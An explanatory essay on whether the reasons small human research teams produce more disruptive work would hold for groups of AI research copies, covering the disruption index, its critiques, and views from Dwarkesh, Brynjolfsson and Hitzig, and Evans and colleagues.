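# Which causes of small-team disruption would operate among AI research copies

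## What small research teams do differently, and what a research copy is

People who work alone or in small teams publish results that open a new direction in their field more often than large teams do. Large teams more often refine or extend an existing direction. Scholars who study science have offered several explanations, including funding, careers, the need for agreement and the way teams use older literature.

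All of these explanations come from observing people. AI developers now also assign research problems to groups of agents, which may all be instances of the same model. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a computer on which to run code. Some explanations that fit human teams may not fit these groups, since an AI model has no mortgage or tenure committee, for example. Others may fit both equally well, and using the same model for every agent may add an effect that human teams lack.

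### The 2019 study

The main evidence on human teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Over 42 million papers came from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles and the citations among them. The rest were 5 million US patents granted from 1976 on and 16 million software projects from 2011 to 2014 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers on GitHub can copy someone else's project and build on it, and Wu, Wang and Evans counted each such copy as a citation.

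The disruption results rest on fewer works than the headline number suggests, because only works with citation links can be scored. Wu and colleagues scored about 24.2 million papers and 2.5 million patents but only 26,900 software projects, so the software result rests on much less data than the figure of 16 million suggests. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint of the same study, used a smaller dataset of more than 50 million works, and that figure still appears in press accounts.

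### How the disruption index works

A citation count measures how much attention a work received, but not whether it started a line of research or finished one. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two physics papers with similar citation counts. One, from 1987, introduced a model of self-organized criticality, and most later papers that cite it do not cite the works in its reference list. The other, from 1995, reported using a gas of sodium atoms to create a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theory had described seventy years earlier. Later papers almost always cite it together with Bose, Einstein and its other predecessors.

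The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith first designed for patents, turns this difference into a number. Take one paper, the focal paper, and collect every later work that cites the paper, its references, or both. Then count:

- n<sub>i</sub>, the later works that cite the focal paper and none of its references;
- n<sub>j</sub>, the later works that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references;
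- n<sub>k</sub>, the later works that cite at least one of its references and not the focal paper.

The index is

D = (n<sub>i</sub> − n<sub>j</sub>) / (n<sub>i</sub> + n<sub>j</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose there are 100 later works. If 60 cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 20 cite only the references, then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The focal paper has largely displaced its predecessors, and the work is disruptive. If the first two counts trade places, so that 20 works cite only the focal paper and 60 cite it together with its references, then D = (20 − 60)/100 = −0.4. Readers then treat the paper as one more step on a known path, and the work is developmental.

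Works that cite only the references count in the denominator but not the numerator, so they pull the score toward zero. If the 60 and the 20 from the disruptive case stay the same but 920 other works cite only the references, D falls from 0.4 to 40/1,000, or 0.04. Many papers cite a famous predecessor that a great many others also cite, so raw scores cluster around zero. Wu and colleagues mostly report percentiles, which are easier to read. On their scale, a score of zero is at the 70th percentile, so most papers are at least slightly developmental.

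The self-organized criticality paper scores 0.86, in the top 1% of all papers, and the Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%. A low score doesn't mean the work is poor, since the Bose–Einstein paper led to a Nobel Prize. Wu and colleagues checked the index in several ways. They found that 877 papers behind Nobel Prizes averaged 0.10, in the top 2%, and that review articles scored lower than the research they reviewed. They also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields. Those named as disruptive averaged about 0.21, and those named as developmental about −0.01. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* that scholars still dispute whether a high score marks a revolutionary discovery.

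### What changes as a team grows

Wu and colleagues found that disruption falls with each added team member in their datasets of papers, patents and software. It drops by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software between teams of one and teams of fifty. These are changes in rank, and the raw scores change much less. Median citations, by contrast, rise as teams grow.

Teams of one to ten authors wrote 98% of the papers, so the contrast that matters in practice is within that range. If team size made no difference, 5% of the papers from teams of any size would be among the most disruptive 5%. Instead, 8.6% of papers by single authors are, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. A single author is about as likely as a team of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5%, and a team of ten is 50% more likely than the baseline to do so. A research manager who looks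 only at citations would conclude that bigger teams are better. The gap in disruption between small and large teams is also wider among the most-cited papers.

The pattern holds in every period that Wu and colleagues examined and in 90% of disciplines. *SciSciNet*, an open database for the study of science, shows the same two trends across 48.6 million publications. The consistent exceptions are engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, while the study's Web of Science data cover only journals. This gap matters here because much of the research that groups of AI agents now do is machine learning, which belongs to computer science. The GitHub data partly fill the gap, since they cover programmers and show the same decline, but they describe finished code, not research.

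### The causes that researchers have proposed

Wu and colleagues measured one possible explanation for small-team disruption, how teams of different sizes use older literature. For most of the others, they cited earlier research on groups or relied on plausibility. Counting those from later work and from interviews about the study, there are seven proposed explanations.

- Risk and funding: a large project needs a steady flow of money and success, so a failure hurts it more, while a small group has in the view of Wu and colleagues more to gain and less to lose from an untested idea.
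- Career and credit: John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation, a news and commentary site, that a gamble by a small team puts fewer careers at stake.
- Consensus: James Evans, one of the three authors of the 2019 study, argues that many people can agree only on a common denominator, and that this tends to be "yesterday's hits".
- Coordination: the organizational psychologist Steve Kozlowski expects a few committed people to break through more often than a big group that struggles to coordinate its members.
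- Hierarchy: according to *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, "tall" teams, in which some members lead and many others support them, produce less novel and more developmental work than flat ones.
- Exchange of ideas: a few people who talk often may pass on half-formed thoughts and unwritten know-how that a large group loses, and Wu's own account of the project, *Small Teams Think Deep*, suggests that large teams may interfere with the insights of individual members.
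- Search of older work: small teams build more on old and little-known results, which Wu's account calls the main driver of the difference.

Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute questions whether team size causes disruption. She told The Conversation that small and large teams may appear at different stages of an idea's development.

The seven proposals overlap, and they are hard to separate in human data. When a large project fails, its leaders lose a grant, its junior members lose a publication, and everyone loses some reputation. If a large team chooses a safe topic, an observer cannot easily tell which of these losses it feared. With a group of AI agents, however, the operator can remove one cause and leave the others in place. For example, the operator can give ten agents a tight budget without giving them careers, or let them vote on a plan in one trial and forbid voting in the next.

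### What a research copy is

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the developer then keeps them fixed. The weights hold the model's knowledge and its habits, such as how it writes code and which solution it tends to propose first for a problem.

To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto a server and starts an instance with some instructions. The instance produces text, which may include commands to run a program or open a document, and the output of those commands comes back as more text. The instance's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, from the opening instructions to the latest experimental result. Each new step depends on both the weights, which don't change, and the context, which grows as the work proceeds. When the session ends, the context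 is lost, except for what the instance has saved in a file or sent elsewhere.

A research copy is a running instance of a model doing research. All copies of a model have identical weights, but each has its own context and has access to another's only if a person or program passes it the text. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two copies with the same instructions can diverge, and one different choice early on can lead to a different experiment.

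In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Each copy ran its own experiments in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and all nine shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a server that scored their ideas. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability a method closed. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The experimenters had given each copy a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to try changing how much weight each piece of training data carried.

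In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel as research agents. The agents worked on faults such as a model flattering its user or saying things it has reason to think are false. Four other agents first wrote a literature survey, which all five read. Each of the five proposed a training method, tested it on a small model, posted the result and the code to a forum, and checked a leaderboard before its next attempt. Every attempt began in a new session, with a memory file that kept a record of what the agent had already tried.

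One "researcher" in that experiment was, by the definition above, a long series of copies, each of which read its predecessor's notes and then worked for a while. Only the file persisted from one attempt to the next. The set-up also shows that separate contexts can hold much the same information, as they do when five agents read the same survey and the same leaderboard.

### How a copy differs from a human colleague

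A new colleague in a human laboratory brings a different education, memories of different papers, and some opinions that the rest of the group finds odd. A new copy starts with the same knowledge and gaps as every other copy, so it adds only working hours and one more attempt from the same source. The difference grows over time, because people change as they work on a problem for years, while a copy with fixed weights learns only through what it writes down or what others place in its context.

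Other differences favour the copies. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh describes companies staffed entirely by future AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer a thousand times, with skills, judgment and tacit knowledge intact, and could copy whole teams that had worked well together, without recruiting or training anyone. Dwarkesh gives this scenario a 25% chance of being roughly right. The systems he describes are also much more advanced than those in the two experiments, whose copies exchanged ordinary text and code through a forum. Even so, every copy already has the knowledge in the model's weights, with no extra effort.

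Dwarkesh thinks it is an advantage that such a company could be the product of a single mind, with one thesis behind everything it does. That may well help a firm that has already decided what to build, but it could hinder research meant to open new directions, because a single thesis leaves little room for colleagues who think it is wrong.

Copies are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, excluding the computers on which the agents trained their test models, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that price an operator can afford many attempts that will probably fail. The operator also decides what each copy sees, with far more control than the head of a human laboratory has, and can keep two copies ignorant of each other, restart one with half of its notes missing, or give all of them the same plan.

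### When a cause carries over

A cause of small-team disruption carries over to copies if it is present among them and pushes their research in the same direction as it pushes research by people.

Some causes may not operate among copies simply because they are absent. For example, people in large teams may avoid risky projects because a failure would damage their careers. If copies have nothing that works like a career, they don't face that pressure. They might face a similar one, such as a score used to decide which copies keep running, so the answer depends on how the group is set up as well as on what an AI model is.

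A cause can also be present among copies but have the opposite effect, in which case it does not carry over. Easy exchange of ideas is supposed to help small human teams produce unusual work. Copies that post every result to a common forum exchange ideas very easily, but if they all then drop their own projects to improve the current leader's method, the exchange has made the group less adventurous.

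In human teams, the kind of research changes with team size, so a cause carries over to AI copies only if its effect grows as more copies work together. Suppose training has made a model cautious, and it picks safe projects just as often when it works alone as when it is one of forty copies. All its research would be developmental, which might be a serious problem, but the number of copies would not be the cause.

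Copies of a model may also act alike because, unlike any two people, they share all their knowledge and habits. If identical weights lead copies to the same few ideas, a group of them could resemble a large team even where none of the seven human causes operates.

### What it would mean to behave like one large team

A thousand copies could work as a thousand small teams or as one enormous one. The disruption index of their research would be the direct test, but it takes years to compute because it depends on how later works cite a paper, and hardly any works have yet followed the research that copies did in 2026. Until then, three signs can stand in for the index. A group of copies behaves like one large team if it pursues few independent directions, tries few risky ideas, and mostly extends recent and popular results.

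Directions are the easiest of these to count. Chen and colleagues sorted every method that their agents proposed into families of similar methods and computed the Shannon entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly a set of items spreads over its categories:

H = −Σ p<sub>f</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>f</sub>

Here p<sub>f</sub> is the share of methods that belong to family f. If twenty methods all belong to one family, H is 0. If they divide equally among four families, H is 2, and 2<sup>H</sup> is 4, the number of families. A weakness for this purpose is that Chen and colleagues took their families from existing literature, so a method unlike anything in that literature would still have to go under a familiar label.

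A high number of directions also doesn't show that they are independent, meaning that one copy's choice of direction did not determine another's. One planner may assign four copies to four families of methods, and all four projects may then depend on the same mistaken assumption the planner made.

Risky projects produce a wider spread of results. In Wu and colleagues' data on human teams, disruptive papers were almost always more likely than developmental ones to be among the 10% least cited, whatever the size of the team. They were less likely than developmental papers to reach the 1% most cited within 20 years of publication, and more likely only after 30. A group that takes risks should therefore have many failures and a few large successes, some of them late. If every project by a group of copies yields a small improvement, the group is probably choosing projects that were unlikely to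 fail.

To see whether a group extends recent and popular results, one can record the age and citation counts of the sources its papers cite or the earlier methods its experiments build on. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans compares the output of big teams to blockbuster sequels and advises funders who want breakthroughs to support many small, largely disconnected efforts. For copies, the nearest equivalent would be many separate lines of work with different starting points and no access to one another's results.

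When the experimenters in the Anthropic experiment left out the different starting points, all the copies quickly settled on similar ideas. Although they worked in separate sandboxes, they were one team when measured by the number of directions they pursued. They made much less progress than the copies with different starting points, but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. A group that behaves like one large team can do very well on a problem like this one, which had a single clear measure of success.

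## Does team size itself cause the difference?

If a laboratory head added six people to a team of four, changed nothing else, and the team's research became less disruptive, team size would be a cause. Wu, Wang and Evans could not run this experiment for their 2019 study because scientists choose their own teams and projects. A theorist may need no colleagues to work on a new equation, while building a particle detector takes hundreds of people. If the project determines both the number of people and the kind of result, putting more copies of a model on a problem will not by itself make the research more developmental.

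### The same scientist in teams of different sizes

One way to get closer to a cause is to follow individual scientists as they move between teams. Wu and colleagues did this in their 2017 preprint with 88,863 scholars who had Google Scholar profiles. They first estimated how disruption changes with team size across all of them:

D<sub>ir</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>m<sub>ir</sub> + ε<sub>ir</sub>

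Here m<sub>ir</sub> is the size of scientist i's r-th smallest team, D<sub>ir</sub> is the disruption of the work from that team, and ε<sub>ir</sub> is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The slope β<sub>1</sub> is the change in disruption for each added member. A second model compares scientists only with their own averages:

D<sub>ir</sub> − D̄<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>(m<sub>ir</sub> − m̄<sub>i</sub>) + ε<sub>ir</sub>

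A scientist who always works alone and always writes disruptive papers affects the slope in the first model but not in the second. The slope was −0.00027 in the first model and −0.00018 in the second, so about two thirds of the effect remains when comparing papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes. The other third reflects differences between scientists in the kind of science they do.

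Scientists may also change subject when they change teams, so Wu and colleagues represented the topic of each paper's title and abstract as 100 numbers and added these to the model. The slope was then −0.00017, still more than 60% of the original. In the published study, they repeated the comparison with 38 million scholars and concluded that team size itself causes most of the difference. They also found that disruption fell with team size both among papers with figures and among papers without figures, which are more likely to be theoretical.

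The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A medical researcher might critique a statistical method in a solo paper and report a clinical trial with thirty colleagues. The two papers share an author and perhaps much of their vocabulary, but only the trial needed thirty people. According to the preprint, its own topic controls may miss such differences between projects. Another weakness of the published study is that its method for distinguishing authors with the same name works better for people in large teams.

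The effect is also small in raw terms. At −0.00018 per member, nine additional authors lower the index by about 0.0016, which is close to the 0.0017 gap in the published study between the average review article and the average original article that it reviews.

Small size does not guarantee disruptive research either. Wu and colleagues looked at 477,702 papers that acknowledged funding from five large government funders, and found that small funded teams were as developmental as large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, applicants may write them to please reviewers, or a small team may stick to the plan it submitted. An operator who makes two copies follow a detailed plan might get the same result.

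### Engineering and computer science

Engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions to the decline in disruption with team size. The data leave out conference papers, so it is hard to tell whether teams in these fields really behave differently or journals are a poor sample of their work.

The study has especially little data on large teams in artificial intelligence. Fewer than 1% of the AI journal articles had more than six authors, and those few varied so much that Wu and colleagues smoothed the curve before drawing it. Someone who claims that small teams disrupt AI research is therefore extending a result from chemistry, medicine and other sciences to a field where the study did not find it. The same caution applies to forecasts about research copies, since the experiments with copies of Claude were all in machine learning.

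### Papers with missing references

Several critics doubt the index itself. It gives the highest possible score to any cited paper for which the database lists no references. No later work can be counted as citing the paper's references, so n<sub>j</sub> and n<sub>k</sub> are both zero and D = n<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub> = 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that 97% of the papers with a disruption score of exactly 1 in the SciSciNet database had no listed references. They opened a random sample of these papers and found that 93% cited earlier work that the database had failed to record.

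Holst and colleagues' criticism concerned change over time, not team size. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that science was becoming less disruptive. A fault in their plotting software hid nearly a million papers with a score of 1 from their charts, but the averages still included them. Older records are more likely to be missing references, and when Holst and colleagues removed the affected papers, the decline in papers' disruptiveness disappeared. A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), reports a substantial decline even with the dataset, metric and exclusions that Holst and colleagues recommend.

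The same error could make small teams look disruptive, because older papers also tend to have fewer authors. It probably does not explain the whole pattern, since Wu and colleagues found that disruption declined with team size within each period as well as across all of them. Their scores also limit how large the error can be. The paper on self-organized criticality, with a score of 0.86, is in their top 1%, so at most 1% of their papers can have a score of 1. Papers with a score of 1 therefore make up at most a fifth of the most disruptive 5%, though they could still inflate the figure for single authors if many of them are editorials or letters.

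The software data are weaker evidence, though they come closest to filling the gap in computer science. On GitHub, 69% of the scored projects had a disruption score of exactly 1, the score Wu and colleagues used to mark software as highly disruptive. A project whose programmers copied no earlier project scores 1 under the formula as soon as someone copies it. Some of the decline in software disruption as teams grow may therefore mean only that one or two programmers start from scratch more often than ten do.

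### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, the index may depend on how many works a paper cites. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rewrote the formula as

D = [(n<sub>i</sub> − n<sub>j</sub>) / (n<sub>i</sub> + n<sub>j</sub>)] / (1 + R), where R = n<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>i</sub> + n<sub>j</sub>)

The part in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1. R has no upper limit, and it grows as reference lists get longer, which pushes the score towards zero. Their companion paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), explains why. A longer list is more likely to include a very famous work, and one such work can make n<sub>k</sub> very large. The average article in the journal *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

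Petersen and colleagues tested the effect using the journal *PNAS*, which began to offer a longer, online-only format in 2011. Articles in that format averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in the standard format, but had nearly the same team sizes and citation counts. The longer-format articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the entire gap.

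Larger teams tend to write longer papers with more references, so this bias could be mistaken for an effect of team size. Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After they controlled for references, citations and year, disruption rose weakly as teams grew from three authors to 25. Teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 of the standard deviation among papers from the same journal and year. They also object to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, because raw scores lie so close together that a tiny change moves a paper past many others.

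This is a serious objection to the size of the effect, but it concerns the average paper, and a small difference in the average can accompany a large difference at the extreme. Wu and colleagues found their largest contrast between single authors and teams of ten among the rare papers far from the average, which matter more to someone hoping for a new direction.

### How long to wait for citations

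Wu and two other colleagues answered the criticism in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They argue that Petersen and colleagues found a positive link between team size and disruption because they counted citations for only five years after publication. Papers by small teams often gather their citations late, so a short window misses much of the evidence that they were disruptive.

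Lin and colleagues first repeated the analysis with the same model and selection rules, and also found that disruption measured over five years rose with team size. They then applied the model to papers from other years, with windows of one to 25 years. The link between team size and disruption turned negative at ten years and stayed negative at 20 and 25, with reference length and citation counts still in the model. To rule out a difference between older and newer papers, they also scored one set of 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window, and the link was again positive with the short window and negative with the long one.

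The reply gives stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because Lin and colleagues did not rerun the version with scores adjusted for journal and year, which had produced the figure of 0.09. The short window alone cannot explain the positive result, since the link in the 2019 study was also negative at five years in an analysis without controls for reference length. The positive result seems to need both the short window and the controls.

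An assessor who in 2031 scores papers that AI copies wrote in 2026 will have five years of citations. Using the controls that Petersen and colleagues recommend, the assessor might conclude that larger groups of copies are more disruptive, and might have to reverse that conclusion in 2036 with ten years of citations.

### Is size a proxy for something else?

The blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (July 2026) describes team size as a visible proxy for how a team combines skills and viewpoints. On this view, a large team that combined them as well as a good small team does would be just as disruptive. The post is based on *Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025), a preprint that no journal had yet reviewed. Zheng and Hou analysed 14 million papers in 19 fields and attributed 75–85% of the effect of team size to what they call collaborative synergy.

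The figure is much less informative than it sounds, because Zheng and Hou did not measure how any team combined its skills. They inferred synergy from how common each team size is in a field, on the assumption that scientists mostly choose sizes that pay off. If L<sub>g</sub> is the number of papers with g authors, then

p<sub>g</sub> = gL<sub>g</sub> / Σ<sub>x</sub> xL<sub>x</sub>

is the share of all author places that belong to teams of size g, and the synergy factor is

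R(g) = z · g · p<sub>g</sub>

The constant z is set to 1/Σ p<sub>g</sub>² so that the costs and benefits of collaboration balance across the field. A field with 100 papers by single authors and 100 by pairs has 300 author places, so p<sub>1</sub> is 1/3, p<sub>2</sub> is 2/3 and z is 1.8. The synergy factor is then 0.6 for single authors and 2.4 for pairs. It is four times as high for pairs simply because they fill twice as many author places and the formula also multiplies by team size.

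Zheng and Hou then fitted a smooth curve to these values and gave each paper the value for its field and team size. Every physics paper with four authors gets about 9.1, however those authors worked together. Since they analysed each field separately, the synergy factor in any one analysis depends only on team size. Their result therefore cannot show that something other than size is responsible, though it can show that the link between size and disruption is not a straight line. Team size also kept a direct effect in 18 of the 19 fields.

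Zheng and Hou do have better evidence that the members of a team matter. They matched papers on team size, date and other characteristics, then compared those with and without an author in the top 10% of the field for earlier disruptive work. Papers with such an author scored 0.0152 higher. In a similar comparison, papers with a highly cited author scored 0.0150 lower than those without one. Each difference is about nine times the drop that the 2017 preprint implies for nine additional authors, although the two studies used different versions of the index. As Zheng and Hou acknowledge, their matching cannot rule out that good projects attract these authors.

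Copies of one model have no such differences in track record, so an operator cannot gain this kind of advantage by choosing among them unless their contexts differ.

### What each explanation implies for copies

The evidence supports a modest negative link between team size and disruption in most fields, at least when citations have had ten years to accumulate, but it does not show that team size causes the difference.

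If team size is a cause among people, it must work through something that changes when a person joins, such as the payroll or the number of opinions to reconcile. An extra copy adds a little to the computing bill and may add no new opinion. So even if Wu and colleagues are right about people, the rate at which disruption falls as human teams grow can't be used to predict what happens with copies.

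If team size is only a proxy for other causes, the number of AI copies in a group isn't enough to predict how disruptive their research will be. A forecaster would have to check whether each proposed cause is present in that group.

If the link between team size and disruption comes mostly from how the disruption index works, the human data give little reason to expect large groups of copies to be less disruptive. Pressure to agree or the effort of coordinating could still narrow the range of approaches a group of copies tries.

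## Three views of how many copies would do research

Hardly anyone has asked directly whether a large group of copies would do the cautious kind of research that large human teams do. But several writers have asked what such a group would be like in general, and their answers lead to different predictions. Dwarkesh thinks a company of copies could work like a single mind. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 small-team study, thinks groups of agents are societies and that research on human groups applies to them. Economists who model AI progress ask how much more research a group does as it grows, and some expect the gains to shrink or stop however able the copies are.

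### A company that works like one mind

A large human company loses a lot of information between its members. In Dwarkesh's example, the chief executive of Google can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and summaries. His plans pass through 30,000 middle managers, some of whom may not want what is best for the company or may lack the judgment to see it. Dwarkesh imagines replacing all these managers with copies of one AI chief executive. Each copy could review code, plan a product or negotiate a contract, and all would have the same aims and judgment.

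The copies would also learn from one another. A central AI would send out specialised copies and take back what they had learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal signals, or changes to its own weights. Dwarkesh expects this to end almost all miscommunication. Even tacit knowledge would reach the whole company intact, and the company would look like one intelligence to an outsider. People teach each other slowly, and he suggests this may be why top achievers in many fields are getting older, since they have more to learn before reaching the frontier.

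Dwarkesh also thinks a bigger population of copies should be more inventive. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains whose inventiveness depends on how freely information moves between people. Dwarkesh adds that, over thousands of years, population size has been the main influence on how fast a society produces new ideas. A company with millions of copies would have more lucky mistakes, deliberate experiments and inventions, and every copy could use them immediately. On this reasoning, large human teams have plenty of ideas but are bad at passing them on, and large groups of copies would not have that problem.

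The copies would do different kinds of work. Dwarkesh expects them to differ most in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which take up much more room in a model than general facts do. A copy that runs a data centre could know every component in it and still know as much physics as the other copies. The central AI could use far more computation than any other part of the company, because its decisions matter most. Dwarkesh pictures it evaluating 1,000 alternative strategies before it picks one. A research director like this could compare many directions without persuading a colleague to spend three years on each.

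Dwarkesh does see limits. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he says internal planning needs an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss, and that a company that grows too large may lose touch with the market. He also wonders whether copies should keep exchanging compressed messages even when they could share everything, because compressing information can turn it into insight.

If Dwarkesh is right, several of the proposed causes of small-team disruption would not apply to copies. Copies with no aims of their own have no careers to protect, and if they can share everything they know, a large group should lose no more half-formed ideas than a small one. Copies would also be easy to coordinate. Dwarkesh cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies grow until organising work inside them costs more than buying it outside. Because coordination would be easier, he expects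 companies of copies to grow much larger than human ones.

### Why AI could favour central direction

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through economic theory. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. Some of it changes from hour to hour, and some of it is tacit. Knowledge is scattered in a laboratory too, where perhaps only one technician knows which of two identical instruments to trust.

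Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafes. If the headquarters owns both cafes, it can make their decisions fit together. If the managers own them, they have a stronger motive to put effort into things like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, since they would keep some of the benefit even if they fell out with the chain. Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. One is the coordination multiplier, c, the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort. The other is local autonomy, a, the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that a manager could realise alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more when

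c > 1 + 3a

If managers could realise 20% of the value on their own, central ownership is better when coordination raises the value of their effort by more than 60%.

This condition assumes that the headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, the model's result matches Hayek's view, and the managers should own the cafes however large the gains from coordination would be. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes such knowledge transferable. AI systems can turn archives and operating records into usable data, learn skilled workers' habits from recordings of them at work, and find patterns that no person could list. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the condition applies again.

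The headquarters also needs enough attention to use what it receives. Suppose there are N local units and the headquarters can follow only K of them. The condition becomes

c > (N/K) × [1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 units and local autonomy of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50 units, but by just over 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI models that read hundreds of pages at once and search large databases increase the number of units headquarters can follow.

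Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples come mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples, and the store managers carried out the plan. A group of research copies could work the same way, with one planner that reads every copy's notes and code and decides what each does next. The planner would also simplify communication. If each of 40 copies sends messages to all the others, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 links, compared with 40 if each sends messages only to the planner.

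The theory leaves some room for local decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage, at least for a while, in rare situations where AI systems have little data. Even in an economy run entirely by AI, messages take time to arrive, and no plan can foresee everything. They also say local decision-making may do better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. This exception is important for research, because work that opens a new direction is innovative and its success is uncertain.

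### Groups of agents as societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always come from the interaction of many different points of view, and they reject the idea that AI will develop into one enormous mind. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence produced new kinds of group. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on knowledge that no one could have worked out alone, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate for longer than any one person was involved. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

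Evans and colleagues see language models as part of the same history, because developers train them on what people have written to and for each other. A model's weights therefore contain a compressed record of human social life. Evans and colleagues expect agents that work together to need what human groups need, such as a division of labour, rules and ways to disagree.

They point out that social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy, roles and norms about conflict affect what groups achieve, and that AI developers have used almost none of this research. Evans co-wrote some of it, including the small-team study and *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, which the essay cites on hierarchy. On team size, the essay cites an older study of the growing share of research that teams produce. It doesn't mention the finding that small teams are more disruptive, so it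 doesn't claim that forty agents will be less disruptive than four, but it does treat size and hierarchy as things that should matter for agents too.

Evans and colleagues are optimistic about what designers could do with this knowledge. An agent with a hard task can already start new copies of itself, give each a part of the task and combine the results. They imagine copies that do this repeatedly, so that a small society forms around each difficult problem and dissolves once it is solved. They write that conflict "is not a bug but a resource", and designers would deliberately build brainstorming and devil's advocacy into these groups.

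Evans and colleagues also respond to the worry that copies are too alike to form a society. They think an agent's identity matters less than how well it performs its role, just as a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. One copy might propose a theory and another try to refute it, and the argument could be useful even though both have the same weights.

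### Disagreement inside a single model

Their main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared the reasoning with that of models without this training, including DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1.

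The reasoning models' text often read like a conversation. Another AI model checked it for questions followed by answers, shifts in point of view, conflicts between points of view, and attempts to reconcile them. At the same text length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to shift its point of view. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and someone who recalled similar reactions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's.

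Counting voices in a text with a single author is a matter of interpretation, so Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

To test whether the conversation helps, they used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They found a pattern in its internal activity that tends to appear when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as in "Oh!", and amplified it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle required combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing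 it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The model also questioned itself and changed its approach more often when the pattern was stronger.

Kim and colleagues also amplified other patterns, chosen at random. Patterns that tend to occur in conversation improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than those that don't. Much of the large gain may therefore come from something specific to surprise, such as a readiness to drop a failing approach.

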